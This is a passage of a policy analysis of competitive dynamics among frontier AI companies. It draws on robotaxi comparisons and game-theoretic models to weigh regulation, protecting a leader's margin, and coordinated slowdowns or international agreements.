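Gan tries to work out how much the prize matters. In the main example, three companies each put half their computing power into making models more capable. Delaying by one more month would reduce the cumulative risk measure by 8.3 percentage points, so something must outweigh that benefit to explain why they don't slow down. Impatience and each company's neglect of the danger it creates for the others together account for only 0.75 points, and the contest for the market accounts for the rest. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, so this split follows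 from the assumptions and was not measured in real companies.

When harm is shared, a company suffers from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so it gains less by holding back. Suppose one company's work carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and its rivals' work carries an independent 10%. If the company stops, the total risk falls only from 11.8% to 10%. By contrast, a robotaxi company that parks its cars removes its whole risk of a ruinous crash. In Stafford and colleagues' model, shared harm also gives the leader a reason to hurry, to finish before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone works only if harm is shared in this way, so Waymo could not have used it to justify driving past school buses.

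The two industries are more alike in how they experience ordinary failures. California sued OpenAI over the July incident, just as Uber and Cruise faced the consequences of their own crashes. The robotaxi evidence is therefore a better guide to how AI companies handle accidents they can survive than to how they handle a risk of catastrophe.

A regulator that can stop one company makes safety risks less attractive to both leading and trailing companies. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. The US Commerce Department used a similar power in June 2026. Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5, the department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend the model under export-control rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic restored its models on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

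That power is weaker than California's power over robotaxis in two ways. First, taking a robotaxi off the road prevents it from hitting anyone, but suspending a model's release doesn't stop the company from using it internally to speed up AI research. Second, if the US government can stop only American companies, a suspension narrows the gap between them and DeepSeek or Alibaba, which gives the next American company to take the lead more reason to hurry.

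Three bills in Congress would give the power a firmer basis in law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any release. Separately, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

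### Whether to protect a careful leader's margin

If leaders become less careful as rivals get closer, a government could try to keep the rivals behind, for example by restricting chip exports or helping companies guard their research. Anthropic's claim that careful developers lose their ability to do safety research when they fall behind supports this policy, as does Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information.

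*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time such a margin could provide. In the main example, a rival country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Limiting the rival's research or the spread of ideas would lengthen the catch-up time. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

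A company's lead improves safety only if the company uses it to slow down, and nothing forces the company to do so. Waymo had several times Tesla's national mileage and still wouldn't pause during school hours. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, objects to "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin). Any leader can describe itself as the careful one, and a government that believes this claim will have helped the company race.

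Protecting a lead can also make rivals more desperate. In the same model, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.8. If export controls widen the gap to 0.6 but also lead both sides to believe that losing would be a disaster, raising enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.6. Protecting a lead raises the leader's safety level only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity.

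Protecting a lead also conflicts with outside scrutiny. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because rivals might learn from it, which is reasonable if Anthropic's lead makes the world safer. But the public then has to trust, in part, that the leader is being cautious. Governments could reduce this problem by letting auditors see everything while keeping the technical details secret.

Gan finds that the opposite policy, in which every company publishes its research findings immediately, could work in principle. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own work, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real open releases come late, leave a lot out, and also help foreign rivals, so today's open-weight laboratories don't show whether the policy would work.

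### Proposals to slow down together

Some of the leading companies say they would rather slow down together than protect their lead. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every offer depended on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

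In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics, including Cory Doctorow and Horowitz, warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

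The critics have a point, because a slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. Musk's support is some evidence that the proposal isn't simply a plot by the leaders, since xAI is behind, but supporting a proposal requires no sacrifice until it becomes binding.

The first formal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

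The choice of policy could make a large difference. In Gan's main example, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. Limiting the share of computing power that every company can use to make models more capable stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partially, and the benefit is much smaller. The 75% is a judgement Gan borrowed from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the exact percentages.

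A limit on American companies alone could backfire. Gan finds that if the foreign rival keeps racing, some rules that make the leading country's own development safer raise the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader late in development, which lets the rival catch up when both have very dangerous technology. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign the White House accord.

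An agreement between the two countries would avoid this, but it would become harder to keep. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain the agreement for only 18.9 months, because monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If both also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring without that commitment would extend it to 31.8 months.
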